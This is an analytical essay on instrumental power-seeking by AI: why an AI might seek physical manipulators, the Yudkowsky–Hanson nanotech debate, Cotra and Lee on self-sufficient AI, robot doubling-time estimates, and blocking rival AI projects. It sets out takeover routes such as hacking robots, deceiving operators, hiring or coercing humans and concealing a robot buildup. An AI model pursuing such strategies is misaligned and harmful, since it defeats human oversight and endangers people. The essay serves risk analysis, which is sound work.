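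The agent also has to know of a plan for gaining power that is reasonably likely to work and is better than the ordinary alternative of doing its job and accepting the help that people offer. For a weak system, a bid for power mostly brings a risk of failure. That changes as the system becomes more capable, so its good behaviour at one level of ability may not carry over to the next. Finally, the agent must have no other value, such as concern for people or respect for their authority, that is strong enough to stop it.

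The three aims depend on these conditions to different degrees. Even an agent buying milk has a reason to avoid being switched off before it gets back, but not afterwards. Seeking manipulators and blocking rivals are harder to justify, because each must also serve the agent's goal better than an easier alternative, such as relying on other people's machines or making a deal with the competitor.

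## Acquiring manipulators: why an AI would want means of physical action

An AI that needs machinery could ask the people who already operate that machinery. To judge when it would do better with manipulators of its own, we need a narrower definition of a manipulator than the one used so far, which is anything through which an agent changes the physical world. That definition would include any chip running a program, since the program warms the chip a little.

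An agent has a means of physical action if it can choose between physical results. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the range of actions open to an agent its "affordances". Their example of an agent with none is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many of these patients can still move their eyes, though, and some have dictated letters that way. A helper who writes down what the patient spells out is a manipulator. An AI sealed in a computer but able to talk to its operators is in much the same position, which is why Bengio and colleagues grant it some affordances.

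One usable test for a manipulator is whether a different instruction from the AI would have led to a different physical result. A machine that the AI has hacked passes, at least until its owner notices. So does a hired worker who follows instructions, although workers can misunderstand, refuse or tell somebody. A mail-order laboratory passes for the products in its catalogue, although the customer can't control how the staff make them, and the staff may refuse the order. A bank account fails because money has no physical effect until somebody accepts it for goods or work, but it is a way to get manipulators.

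A persuaded official is harder to classify. Suppose an AI convinces a minister that the country needs a new power station, and she orders one. If the AI asked her next year to pull it down, she would probably refuse. The AI has influence over someone who controls manipulators, and it got the power station because she agreed with it. If she came to sign whatever the AI drafted, the builders would in effect be working for the AI. The difference between influence and control appears when the AI and the other party want different things. Legal ownership matters less, because an intruder can steer a robot that a company owns.

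People can also act on an AI's words when no agent is steering them. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page in their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The model wasn't pursuing that result, so the crowd was not its manipulator. But the case suggests that an AI that wanted a crowd could gather one with little effort.

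### Borrowed hands and owned ones

The argument that an AI would seek manipulators can be set out in three premises:

1. Most goals concern the physical world, or depend on hardware that is part of it.
2. Borrowed hands are slow and limited, and people can withdraw them.
3. The AI can get hands that it controls at an acceptable cost and risk.

If all three hold, the AI serves its goal better by getting manipulators of its own.

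The first premise is easy to accept for an AI that wants paperclips, cured patients or profits, but less obvious for one whose goal a computer could satisfy internally. If training left an AI with no aim except a high number in the memory that records its reward, it could write the number there itself and would have no use for robots.

Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* describes an AI of this sort that still wants factories. Its goal has settled on one area of memory, but it values any matter in the same physical state as that area when it holds a "1". It would therefore like to put as much matter as possible into that state, much like a paperclip-maker. This reasoning works only if the goal covers copies of the memory. Bengio and colleagues argue, without relying on copies, that an AI that had seized control of its own reward would want the reward to continue, and would protect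 itself and gather resources to ensure that it did. The computer needs electricity and spare parts, and people could take it back.

How much physical control such an AI would want depends on how long it cares about its number. It needs none to keep the number high for the next hour, but over a million years it would need something to replace the hardware many times. Even then, physical control would only improve its chance of keeping what it already has, and trying to seize a power station might be the quickest way to lose it. The objection therefore succeeds for satiable goals with a short horizon and weakens as the horizon grows.

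The second and third premises are best taken together, because the AI's choice depends on how human labour compares with robot labour. Suppose people supply an AI's project with 100 units of physical work a month. The AI could have them build robots instead, which would take 12 months, contribute nothing to the project in the meantime and then provide 300 units a month. If nothing interrupts the plan, the robots will have done 1,800 units of work by the end of month 18, the same total the people would have supplied by then.

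If there is also a 5% chance each month that people withdraw their help for good, borrowed labour lasts 19 full months on average, so the AI can expect no more than 1,900 units from it, however long it waits. The robots' expected output has no such limit, provided that nobody can take them away. The risk of withdrawal is therefore a reason to build robots, but it is also the main threat to building them, since the chance that help lasts long enough to finish them is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54%. Even so, building robots has the higher expected total from the twentieth month onwards. If the task ends after a year, the AI should use borrowed labour instead.

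Arbital sets similar conditions for wanting factories. An agent would want one to the extent that it uses materials repetitively and a separate installation can prepare them better. It would want a general-purpose factory if its products share manufacturing steps, or if the equipment costs too much to duplicate. The list assumes an agent that always picks the most efficient strategy. Arbital notes that this is much less likely to hold early in an AI's growth, when it might be relying on people to do physical work for it.

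Whether the AI could acquire manipulators depends partly on how much it could do with intelligence alone. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft book chapter, responded to the claim people sometimes make that intelligence is no match for a gun. He replied that this treats guns as if they "had grown on trees". Humans began with poor claws and teeth and eventually built tanks because they could invent their own weapons. This supports the idea that a clever agent can start from weak tools. But it took our ancestors a very long time and many pairs of hands, and an AI would have to be far quicker to do the same before anyone stopped it.

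### The argument from speed

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a superintelligent AI would want its own means of physical action because relying on humans would be too slow. He imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and so does about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. If a technician takes ten minutes to answer a message, the AI waits the equivalent of 19 years. A parcel that takes a day to arrive keeps it waiting the equivalent of 2,700 years.

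The figure of a million is an assumption, but hardware speeds make it less arbitrary than it sounds. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky compares neurons that fire about a hundred times a second with chips that run at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of 20 million (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). The ratio doesn't measure how fast an AI would think, because a chip may need a huge number of cycles for what brain tissue does in one step. An AI might think only ten times faster than we do.

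If a project requires ten years of human thought and one year of building, a millionfold speed-up in thought cuts the thinking to about five minutes, but the building still takes a year. Doubling the speed of thought again would save less than three minutes, whereas doubling the speed of construction would save six months. An AI in this position should therefore spend its effort on acting faster, which gives it a reason to seek manipulators.

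Yudkowsky thinks the natural first aim of a superintelligent AI would be to get what he calls rapid infrastructure, means of changing the physical world on a large scale in a short time. With it, events would move at the AI's own speed instead of that of couriers and technicians, and people may not have time to respond. He adds that an AI with rapid infrastructure would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

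A fast-thinking AI could, however, pause itself or work on something else while it waits for a delivery. Waiting is a problem only because something might go wrong in the meantime. Its operators could become suspicious and cut the power, or another laboratory could finish a rival system. The argument from speed is therefore strong for an AI that is likely to be found out, and much weaker for one that people trust and expect to leave running for years. Heavy objects also take time to start and stop, however fast the AI controlling them thinks, so an AI that wants speed has a reason to prefer small machines.

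### Molecular nanotechnology

Yudkowsky expected rapid infrastructure to come from molecular nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom with machinery the size of molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. Yudkowsky chose it partly because each operation would be very fast at that scale. His other reason was that atoms are precise, ready-made parts that exist everywhere, so the machines could build copies of themselves. The copies could do the same, and twenty rounds of doubling would turn one machine into about a million.

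He sketches a route from commercial laboratories to working nanotechnology that takes about a week, and says he made the scenario up. He puts more weight on the general method, which he compares to breaking into a computer system. An intruder combines several small weaknesses to gain full control and, if one way in is blocked, tries another. Showing that one route fails would therefore not refute him. This also makes the claim hard to test, because it rests mostly on the idea that something cleverer than us would find a way.

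Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, and some people who take the risks of AI seriously have doubted that the argument should depend on one. *For FAI*, written by someone who has done some materials science, complains that enthusiasts gloss over the physics in a way that "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". It argues that a smarter-than-human AI could be very hard to control even if such a factory is unlikely to be involved.

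Some of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, separates the assumption that atom-scale manufacturing becomes cheap from the assumption that general-purpose plants, fed with a few raw materials, replace most specialised ones. The first could come true without the second, in which case we might get better computers and medical devices from molecular manufacturing but still make them in thousands of different factories. Yudkowsky's scenario requires both, as well as plants that can run and copy themselves without people.

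A further doubt is that new technologies can take decades to develop. *Contra EY* reports that the Wright brothers spent four years on their first successful aeroplane and mass production took another 23, while mRNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the first synthesis of the molecule to mass manufacture. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that much of this time went on human thinking, or on waiting for money and other inventions. But even if physical building and testing filled only a tenth of the aeroplane's 27 years, that is still 2.7 years, far more than a week. To get down to a week, the AI would have to replace nearly all the experiments with calculation, or run them on something very fast.

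Yudkowsky recognises part of this difficulty. In the debate he praises Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* for its cautious assumptions, but he rejects its assumption that a failed component fails visibly, at once and without side effects. Experience with debugging software suggests otherwise, he argues, because programmers control every bit in a computer and still need enormous effort to make the bits do what they want. He concludes that design would remain hard after manufacturing became easy. This may hold back human engineers more than a superintelligence, which is by definition much better at design. The one-week scenario depends on how far a superintelligence could debug a machine that it had never been able to observe.

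### Hanson on manufacturing

Hanson's main objection in the debate is economic. He thinks people saw computing move from shared mainframes to personal machines and wrongly expected manufacturing to follow, with a box in every home that makes anything. He sees no general law that production becomes more local. Large plants have a cost advantage in processing bulk materials, because output grows with a plant's volume while the cost of its machinery grows roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the output therefore needs machinery that costs only about four times as much. Small plants save on transport and can vary their products more easily. Which advantage is larger varies by industry and over time.

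He adds that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality. They rely on skilled workers whose knowledge nobody has written down, and they would automate more if they knew how. An AI that copied every published manual could still lack what it needed to run a plant. Hanson has argued more generally that futurists underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. Small isolated groups keep getting more capable, but groups that trade with the rest of the world also improve and stay far ahead.

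Hanson tells Yudkowsky that an AI would find it harder to build what it needs undetected when manufacturing is less local. Yudkowsky answers that a socially skilled AI could use excuses or bribes to cover almost anything it did. He says biologists already order proteins from outside firms, and an AI could do the same without raising an alarm. When Hanson doubts that a few mail-order proteins would be enough to take over the world, Yudkowsky points to ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, as proof that general molecular factories can copy themselves.

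In his last comment in the exchange, Hanson points out how much this assumes. A week-old AI with no visible achievement except a small order would have to know enough to build an industry that is physically tiny yet more powerful than the rest of the world's combined. Yudkowsky doesn't answer this in the printed discussion, and his next comment is about how much computing power a mind needs. Ribosomes show that self-copying molecular machines are possible, but not that anyone could design a much more versatile kind and have it work at the first or second attempt.

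Yudkowsky has a better answer elsewhere in the debate. He guesses that a government with a single modern computer in 1950 could not have taken over the world, because the power of modern computing depends on a supply chain of chip factories that the government would not have had. A machine that could make all its own parts would not need an outside supply chain and might be decisive. He also admits that self-copying comes in degrees, since a set of machines might make 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside. He therefore concedes a good deal to Hanson, because whoever sells that chip can stop the whole process.

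More recently, Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that an AI wouldn't have to start with a separate economy. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of the supplement, they expect it to run on our computers, take control of industrial machines we have built, and use existing robots to build better robot factories until it no longer needs us. But while it grows this way, the AI stays inside the network that Hanson describes. It buys parts, uses other people's electricity and leaves records, so somebody can notice it or cut it off at each step.

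### Four kinds of manipulator

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI would still have slower options if nanotechnology proved impossible. He explains that nanotechnology would be especially useful because an AI could develop it secretly within weeks, run it without people and use it to strike before anyone responded. It would also provide much better computers that did not depend on a few vulnerable data centres. Ordinary robots lack most of these advantages, since people would see a robot economy being built and could attack it.

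Turchin then imagines a world with no nanotechnology and no extreme superintelligence. An AI gains power in one country through human figureheads, has robots build more robots there for about a year, and finally attacks everyone else. He names chip factories as the main difficulty. The robot economy would have to grow about as large as the world economy, and he admits that hiding it could be hard. Other AIs might use the delay to take over other countries. The scenario has many parts that could fail, and he gives little argument for his estimate of a year.

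His more useful point is that an AI needs an independent robotic infrastructure only to keep running in a world without humans. It could kill everyone without robots, but it would then lose the people who keep it running. It could also rule the world without robots, by controlling people. The case for seeking some manipulators is therefore much broader than the case for replacing all human labour, and an AI might stop anywhere between the two.

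| Manipulator | Speed | Reliability | Visibility | Dependence on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired or persuaded humans | Available at once, at human working pace | People misunderstand, refuse or change their minds | Low for ordinary jobs, higher as more people learn the plan | Complete |
| Existing machines | Available at once, at machine pace | Good at the tasks they were built for, until the owner steps in | Low during normal work, high when they do something odd | High, for power, parts and repairs |
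| Purpose-built robots and factories | Years to set up; stock might then double in about a year | Good after testing | High, because of sites, deliveries and electricity use | High at first, falling as robots make more of their own parts |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Stock might double in days or weeks, if it works | Unknown | Low at first | Low once it works |

Humans are the most versatile manipulators available now, and Bengio and colleagues expect a rogue AI to depend on them until robots are as dexterous and common as people. An AI with money can hire people. In a strict hierarchy, it may need to persuade only the person at the top, who then directs everyone below. But a failed attempt at persuasion can reveal part of the plan, so Bengio and colleagues think an AI might spend a long time building trust first. Paid jobs are less likely to reveal the plan, because someone hired to collect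 a parcel doesn't need to know what it is for.

AI direction could also make human workers more productive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, describes workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI advises them in real time. It estimates that individual workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual labour force. Multiplied together, these factors would raise physical output roughly tenfold. They are guesses based on differences in wages and in productivity between firms. The tripling for firms, for example, assumes that the average firm could match the best ones, but the best may owe some of their lead to location or market power, which an AI can't give to every firm.

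Forethought estimates how fast robots could multiply by asking how long a stock of machines would take to produce new machines worth as much as itself. American manufacturing produced goods worth about half the value of its physical capital in 2022, which suggests a doubling time of two years. AI might shorten this to a year or less by directing the work better. By comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. The estimate assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that factories can make all the machines that factories need.

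The much shorter doubling times estimated for tiny machines are based on biology. Fruit fly populations can double within days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit for machines that copy themselves. Small things grow faster, partly because they have more surface area per gram through which to take in material. But a machine that could make turbines and chips as well as copies of itself would be much more complicated than a fruit fly, which only makes more fruit flies. Nobody knows how much slower that would make the machine.

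An AI doesn't have to choose one kind of manipulator. It could hire people to connect machines, then use the machines to build robots. The comparison suggests that it would start with people and existing machines because they are more available and less conspicuous. A cautious AI might rely on them for a long time, since building robots on a large scale is the hardest step to hide.

### Physical access in late 2026

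Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation on the safety of AI-controlled robots, write that digital AI "acts on the physical world only through human hands". This is still nearly true of general-purpose models, but it leaves out the machines that software already controls, most clearly self-driving cars. Fast Company (2026) reported in February that these cars increasingly work without the expensive sensors that earlier models used. It calls driving a good first test because roads have fairly clear rules, and says that other physical tasks are harder to automate. An AI built for driving is also a narrow system that controls a powerful machine but doesn't plan projects that would need one.

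Companies are trying to give humanoid robots a wider range of skills. Yudkowsky and Soares think software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, and they point to recent progress from training in fast simulations. If they are right, a much more capable AI could make existing robots better manipulators without building anything. It could take control of the robots by hacking them or deceiving their operators, or companies might put it in charge of them.

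The shortage of training data suggests that developing capable robots will take some work. Office work produces documents that an AI can learn from, but a plumber's movements go unrecorded unless somebody pays to capture them. In October 2026, the data company HUMXN (2026) offered free plumbing, electrical work and carpet cleaning to qualifying homeowners in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami, to turn the tradespeople's work into training data for robots. Researchers disagree widely about how soon machines could do without human labour altogether. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra expects this to happen soon, while Lee doubts that it ever will.

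Hiring people is easier. In February, *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) described a new online marketplace where AI agents can hire humans for physical tasks. By early December, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. An agent can connect through a software interface, post a job and set a budget, and the service holds the payment in escrow. The company's examples include inspecting a shop front, collecting a package and documenting an event.

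The number of profiles measures how many people have signed up, not how many jobs they have done or how many of their customers were AI agents. Still, an AI agent with a budget can now hire a stranger for a simple errand in many parts of the world. That person is a manipulator for as long as the errand lasts, by the test of whether a different instruction would lead to a different result. The agent's control ends with the errand, because the worker can turn down the next job, the marketplace can close the account, and whoever supplies the agent's money can stop paying.

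## How long an AI would depend on human labour

An AI relies on far more people than it could hire through a marketplace, including data centre technicians, power station engineers and the miners who extract the metals for its chips. As Turchin notes, an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep it running, so one with long-range goals has a strong reason to keep them alive and working. Extra robots don't remove that reason if people still have to charge and repair them, so the AI's search for manipulators isn't complete until the machines can maintain themselves.

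Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls this condition self-sufficient AI. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The robots must already be in place when the people die, so an AI able to run a power grid through robots would not meet the definition if people had kept that job for themselves.

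### What the machines would have to do

Repair would be the most urgent job, because pumps seize and cables corrode. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, computers and buildings from the first day. The AIs could at first make more copies of themselves by shrinking their software so that more of it fits on the same chips. Cotra expects such savings to run out, after which the AIs would need new hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and construct more buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

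The robots would also have to build more robots. Forethought notes that a single robot probably couldn't copy itself. More plausibly, a set of factories would together make every part, including the parts for their own machines.

Durability matters too. Suppose it takes six weeks of a robot's work to make another robot, including its share of the mining and smelting. A robot that lasts a year can make eight others before it wears out. One that lasts five weeks can't replace itself, so a population of such robots shrinks however large it starts.

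No industry is close to running without human labour. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing all the people from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. Combine harvesters let a farmer grow far more than a medieval peasant could, but without farmers they would sit idle. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which some output would first continue without people. At "parity", losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, much as a chess computer gains nothing from a human partner.

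Even AIs that were adequate at making AI would not be quite self-sufficient. If 10% of the chips failed each year and the machines, unaided, could replace only half of them, the AI population would still slowly die out.

### Cotra and Lee on the date

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee accept the same definition of self-sufficient AI but disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and her January post allows that it might come within five. Lee, who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

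Lee expects humanoid robots to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to "100 million or a billion" cheap, easily repaired machines, and he doesn't think anyone has the prototype yet. He reasons largely from machines he has watched. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked and needed no major breakthrough in hardware. The company behind them is now far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human maintenance and thin profits held them back.

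Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are limited more by their control than by their bodies. If so, a better AI could make existing models useful, and the remaining question would be how many it needs. Lee replies that robots are still much worse than people at handling objects and wear out too soon. A human body can work for decades and heal from minor injuries, while a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would not be profitable.

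They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that Hanson thinks manufacturers depend on. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating those jobs would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

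Lee doubts that automating a chip factory would pay so well, since he assumes machines already do most of the routine work and the staff are there to fix them. Cotra answers that chip makers can't expand fast enough to meet demand from AI companies, so anything that helps them open more factories is worth a lot. This argument is convincing for chip factories, but less so for the thousands of firms that supply them with valves, solvents and packaging. Cotra relies on general-purpose robotics to cover those suppliers. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because they trained on a very broad range of text, and she expects physical skills to arrive together in a similar way.

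Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. A robot arm fixed to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can bring parts to it. On this view, robotics could improve for a long time without making people unnecessary.

Cotra also considers a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee grants that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take a different kind of technology and decades of development. He says we can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but none that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

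There is little evidence to settle this part of the dispute. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. Until someone does this for self-copying machines, there is little basis for a confident date for Cotra's second route.

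Over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoids and how well they work. Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how fast factories make humanoids. If general-purpose robotics stagnated completely, she would push back her dates for the robot route. Lee would also watch cost and ease of repair. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, "even if they're not amazing", would be a sign that he is wrong.

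### Robots in 2026

The number of humanoid robots is rising rapidly. According to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier. Another research firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, which took its running total past 38,000, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

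Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one firm's figure of 19,100, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. Both describe steep growth from a very small base.

Most of these machines do little to make AI less dependent on people. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies seeking data to improve AI models had bought many of them, and that carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers in their plants (Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026)). AgiBot,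 the largest seller in IDC's count, has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a Chinese theme park and 100 working as shopping guides in ASDA stores. One of its wheeled models does more demanding work, inspecting tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang.

By Lee's test, the growth in robot shipments is some evidence for Cotra's view. It would be much stronger evidence if customers were buying the robots to do ordinary work and keeping them running for years.

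Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous and much less versatile. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives a stock of 5 million at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation forecasts that annual installations will grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which does not resemble the growth of robots that multiply on their own.

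Robots are still less dexterous than people. The federation said in a September press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), that humanoids often need a person to control them remotely and still lack robust manipulation. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand with 94 touch sensors in one robot hand. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while one of the most advanced five-fingered robot hands can carry four.

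However, robots may not need hands as good as ours. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Current AI systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. Lee similarly concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if we redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

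### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for what might happen once robot factories build more and better robot factories. It describes three stages, which differ in how much the AI depends on people.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour, which Forethought thinks might raise output roughly tenfold. The AI still depends completely on people then. Lee thinks a whole society of workers directed by AI could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't accept such a society.

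The next stage is autonomous robot factories. Machines take over one task after another until people do only the work at which they have a strong relative advantage, and eventually machines do that work too. An AI becomes self-sufficient at the end of this stage, when the factories can reproduce themselves without human help. The last stage is nanotechnology, which an AI might reach without most of the robot factories if Cotra's laboratory route works.

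Forethought also reaches its initial doubling time of about a year by comparing a robot's price with the value of its work. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker can rent space in existing factories, and a robot population that doubles this quickly would soon need new ones. The cost of building them, and of doing so quickly, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management then lowers it to about a year.

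Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure from different data. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the steel that machine makers buy. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put all its output into making more of itself. With robots and chips in place of workers, and with 2017 production methods, his modelled economy doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. The present economy can't grow this fast because there would be no workers available to staff the extra factories.

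A constant doubling time makes the rest a short calculation. If N₀ robots double every T years, they reach N robots after

T × log₂(N/N₀) years.

We assume a stock of 100,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, which is a generous round figure. For the target, we use both ends of Lee's range, 100 million and a billion. If each robot works around the clock and replaces three people on eight-hour shifts, a billion robots could do the work of three billion people, which is most of the world's workforce.

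An AI might need to replace only the human labour that sustains it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the number is 30 million, 10 million robots could cover their hours by each working three times as long as a person.

| Robots to reach | Doublings from 100,000 | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings |
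| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 100 million | 10.0 | 10.0 years | 19.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 1 billion | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 26.6 years | 5.7 years |

The last column accounts for things usually getting cheaper as people make more of them. Based on past cost declines in various industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. The figure for the economy as a whole is three doublings. At that rate of improvement, the final tenfold increase takes about four months, so the size of the target makes little difference.

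These years start only once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies and the robots last long enough to pay for themselves. Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about when that will be. Growth in the early years may also be faster than the table shows, because people and existing factories would help make the first robots. Binder expects production to go from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years of an AI that can do all human cognitive work. Other things would grow more slowly. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time.

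### Physical bottlenecks

*And then we get the robots* argues that a very intelligent AI would still have to wait for experiments. It can test new software inside a computer, but to learn whether an artificial skin survives a month of hard use, someone has to make the skin and use it for a month. Simulations would cut the number of prototypes without removing the need for them. Robots that practise in the real world also need time and space, and they break things.

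Binder replies that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Existing robot bodies can therefore do skilled work, and an AI that could control them as well as a person does would not have to wait for new kinds of artificial muscle or skin. This is a good argument that robots could do many jobs soon, but people installed and repaired those machines, so the examples don't show that machines could maintain themselves.

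The same gap appears in his reply about tasks that resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. That may be right about growth, but an economy 20 times larger would still stop without the people who do the remaining task. Growth could therefore be explosive for years before AI became self-sufficient. Binder thinks we would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then, while Lee expects them to be the slowest to automate.

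*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider economic debate, considers nine objections to the idea that AI could bring explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence is unwarranted and lists physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions.

### Building the robots openly

Companies and governments have their own reasons to build a robot industry, so an AI may not have to build one secretly, or at all. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A country that banned such robots would fall behind one that allowed them. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including of weapons. Forethought likewise expects rival states to compete for the military technologies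 that cheap robot labour would make possible.

Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks are unlikely to delay this by more than a couple of years. If so, an AI that wanted to be independent of people could work towards that by doing its job well while its customers paid for the robots.

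The AI would still have to gain control of the robots. Many companies would own them, some robots would run on rival AI systems, and the owners could switch them off. Governments could also reserve certain jobs for people, such as restarting a power grid after a failure. That would reduce efficiency, and Binder doubts that every country would accept such limits for long.

An AI's dependence on human labour would protect people's lives better than it would protect their power. Like Turchin, Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. It might persuade some of them to help and coerce others. She therefore wants to track how many people AI systems need as that number falls. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would have to keep much of the world economy going, while one that needed only a few thousand could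 perhaps rely on willing defectors and people it had threatened.

Lee doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, even in a highly automated economy. If a machine at a mine in Chile needs human help with 1% of its work, someone has to be at that mine. The same is true of work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. The more widely such jobs are spread, the harder it would be for an AI to do without a functioning human society.

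Needing human labour would deter an AI from getting rid of people only if it cared about what happened after the power failed and knew how much it still depended on them. An AI whose goal covered only this week would lose little if the grid failed next month. An AI that overestimated its robots might get rid of people too early and discover only afterwards that the robots could not repair themselves.

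## Preventing rival AI projects: the argument

An AI that depends on human labour might be willing to wait years for better robots. Waiting becomes much riskier if somebody else is about to finish a second superintelligence. Rival projects can take four forms:

- A human team somewhere else is still building its AI.
- A finished AI with other goals is already running.
- The developer of the first AI starts a second system. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, consider this the most immediate risk to an AI that has escaped, because its owners probably still have its code and could run a copy to hunt it down.
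- The first AI builds a successor that turns out to want something else.

An AI has a reason to stop other AIs that would succeed at its expense, but no general reason to stop other AIs from existing, since an exact copy working for the same result is usually an ally.

### Stopping a rival before it exists

The case for acting against rivals early combines three claims:

1. A second superintelligence with different goals could take resources that the first would have used, or destroy it.
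2. Stopping a project is far cheaper than fighting the superintelligence it would have produced.
3. Other people decide when the project will finish, so the AI doesn't control how long the cheap option lasts.

Arbital lists "Prevent competitors from coming into existence" among the strategies that would probably suit most goals, right after defending one's own resources. The same entry says an AI might hurry to distant galaxies before another intelligence could arise there and seize the matter or become a threat. That reason for hurrying may disappear if the AI works out why we see no sign of aliens and concludes that nobody else is out there.

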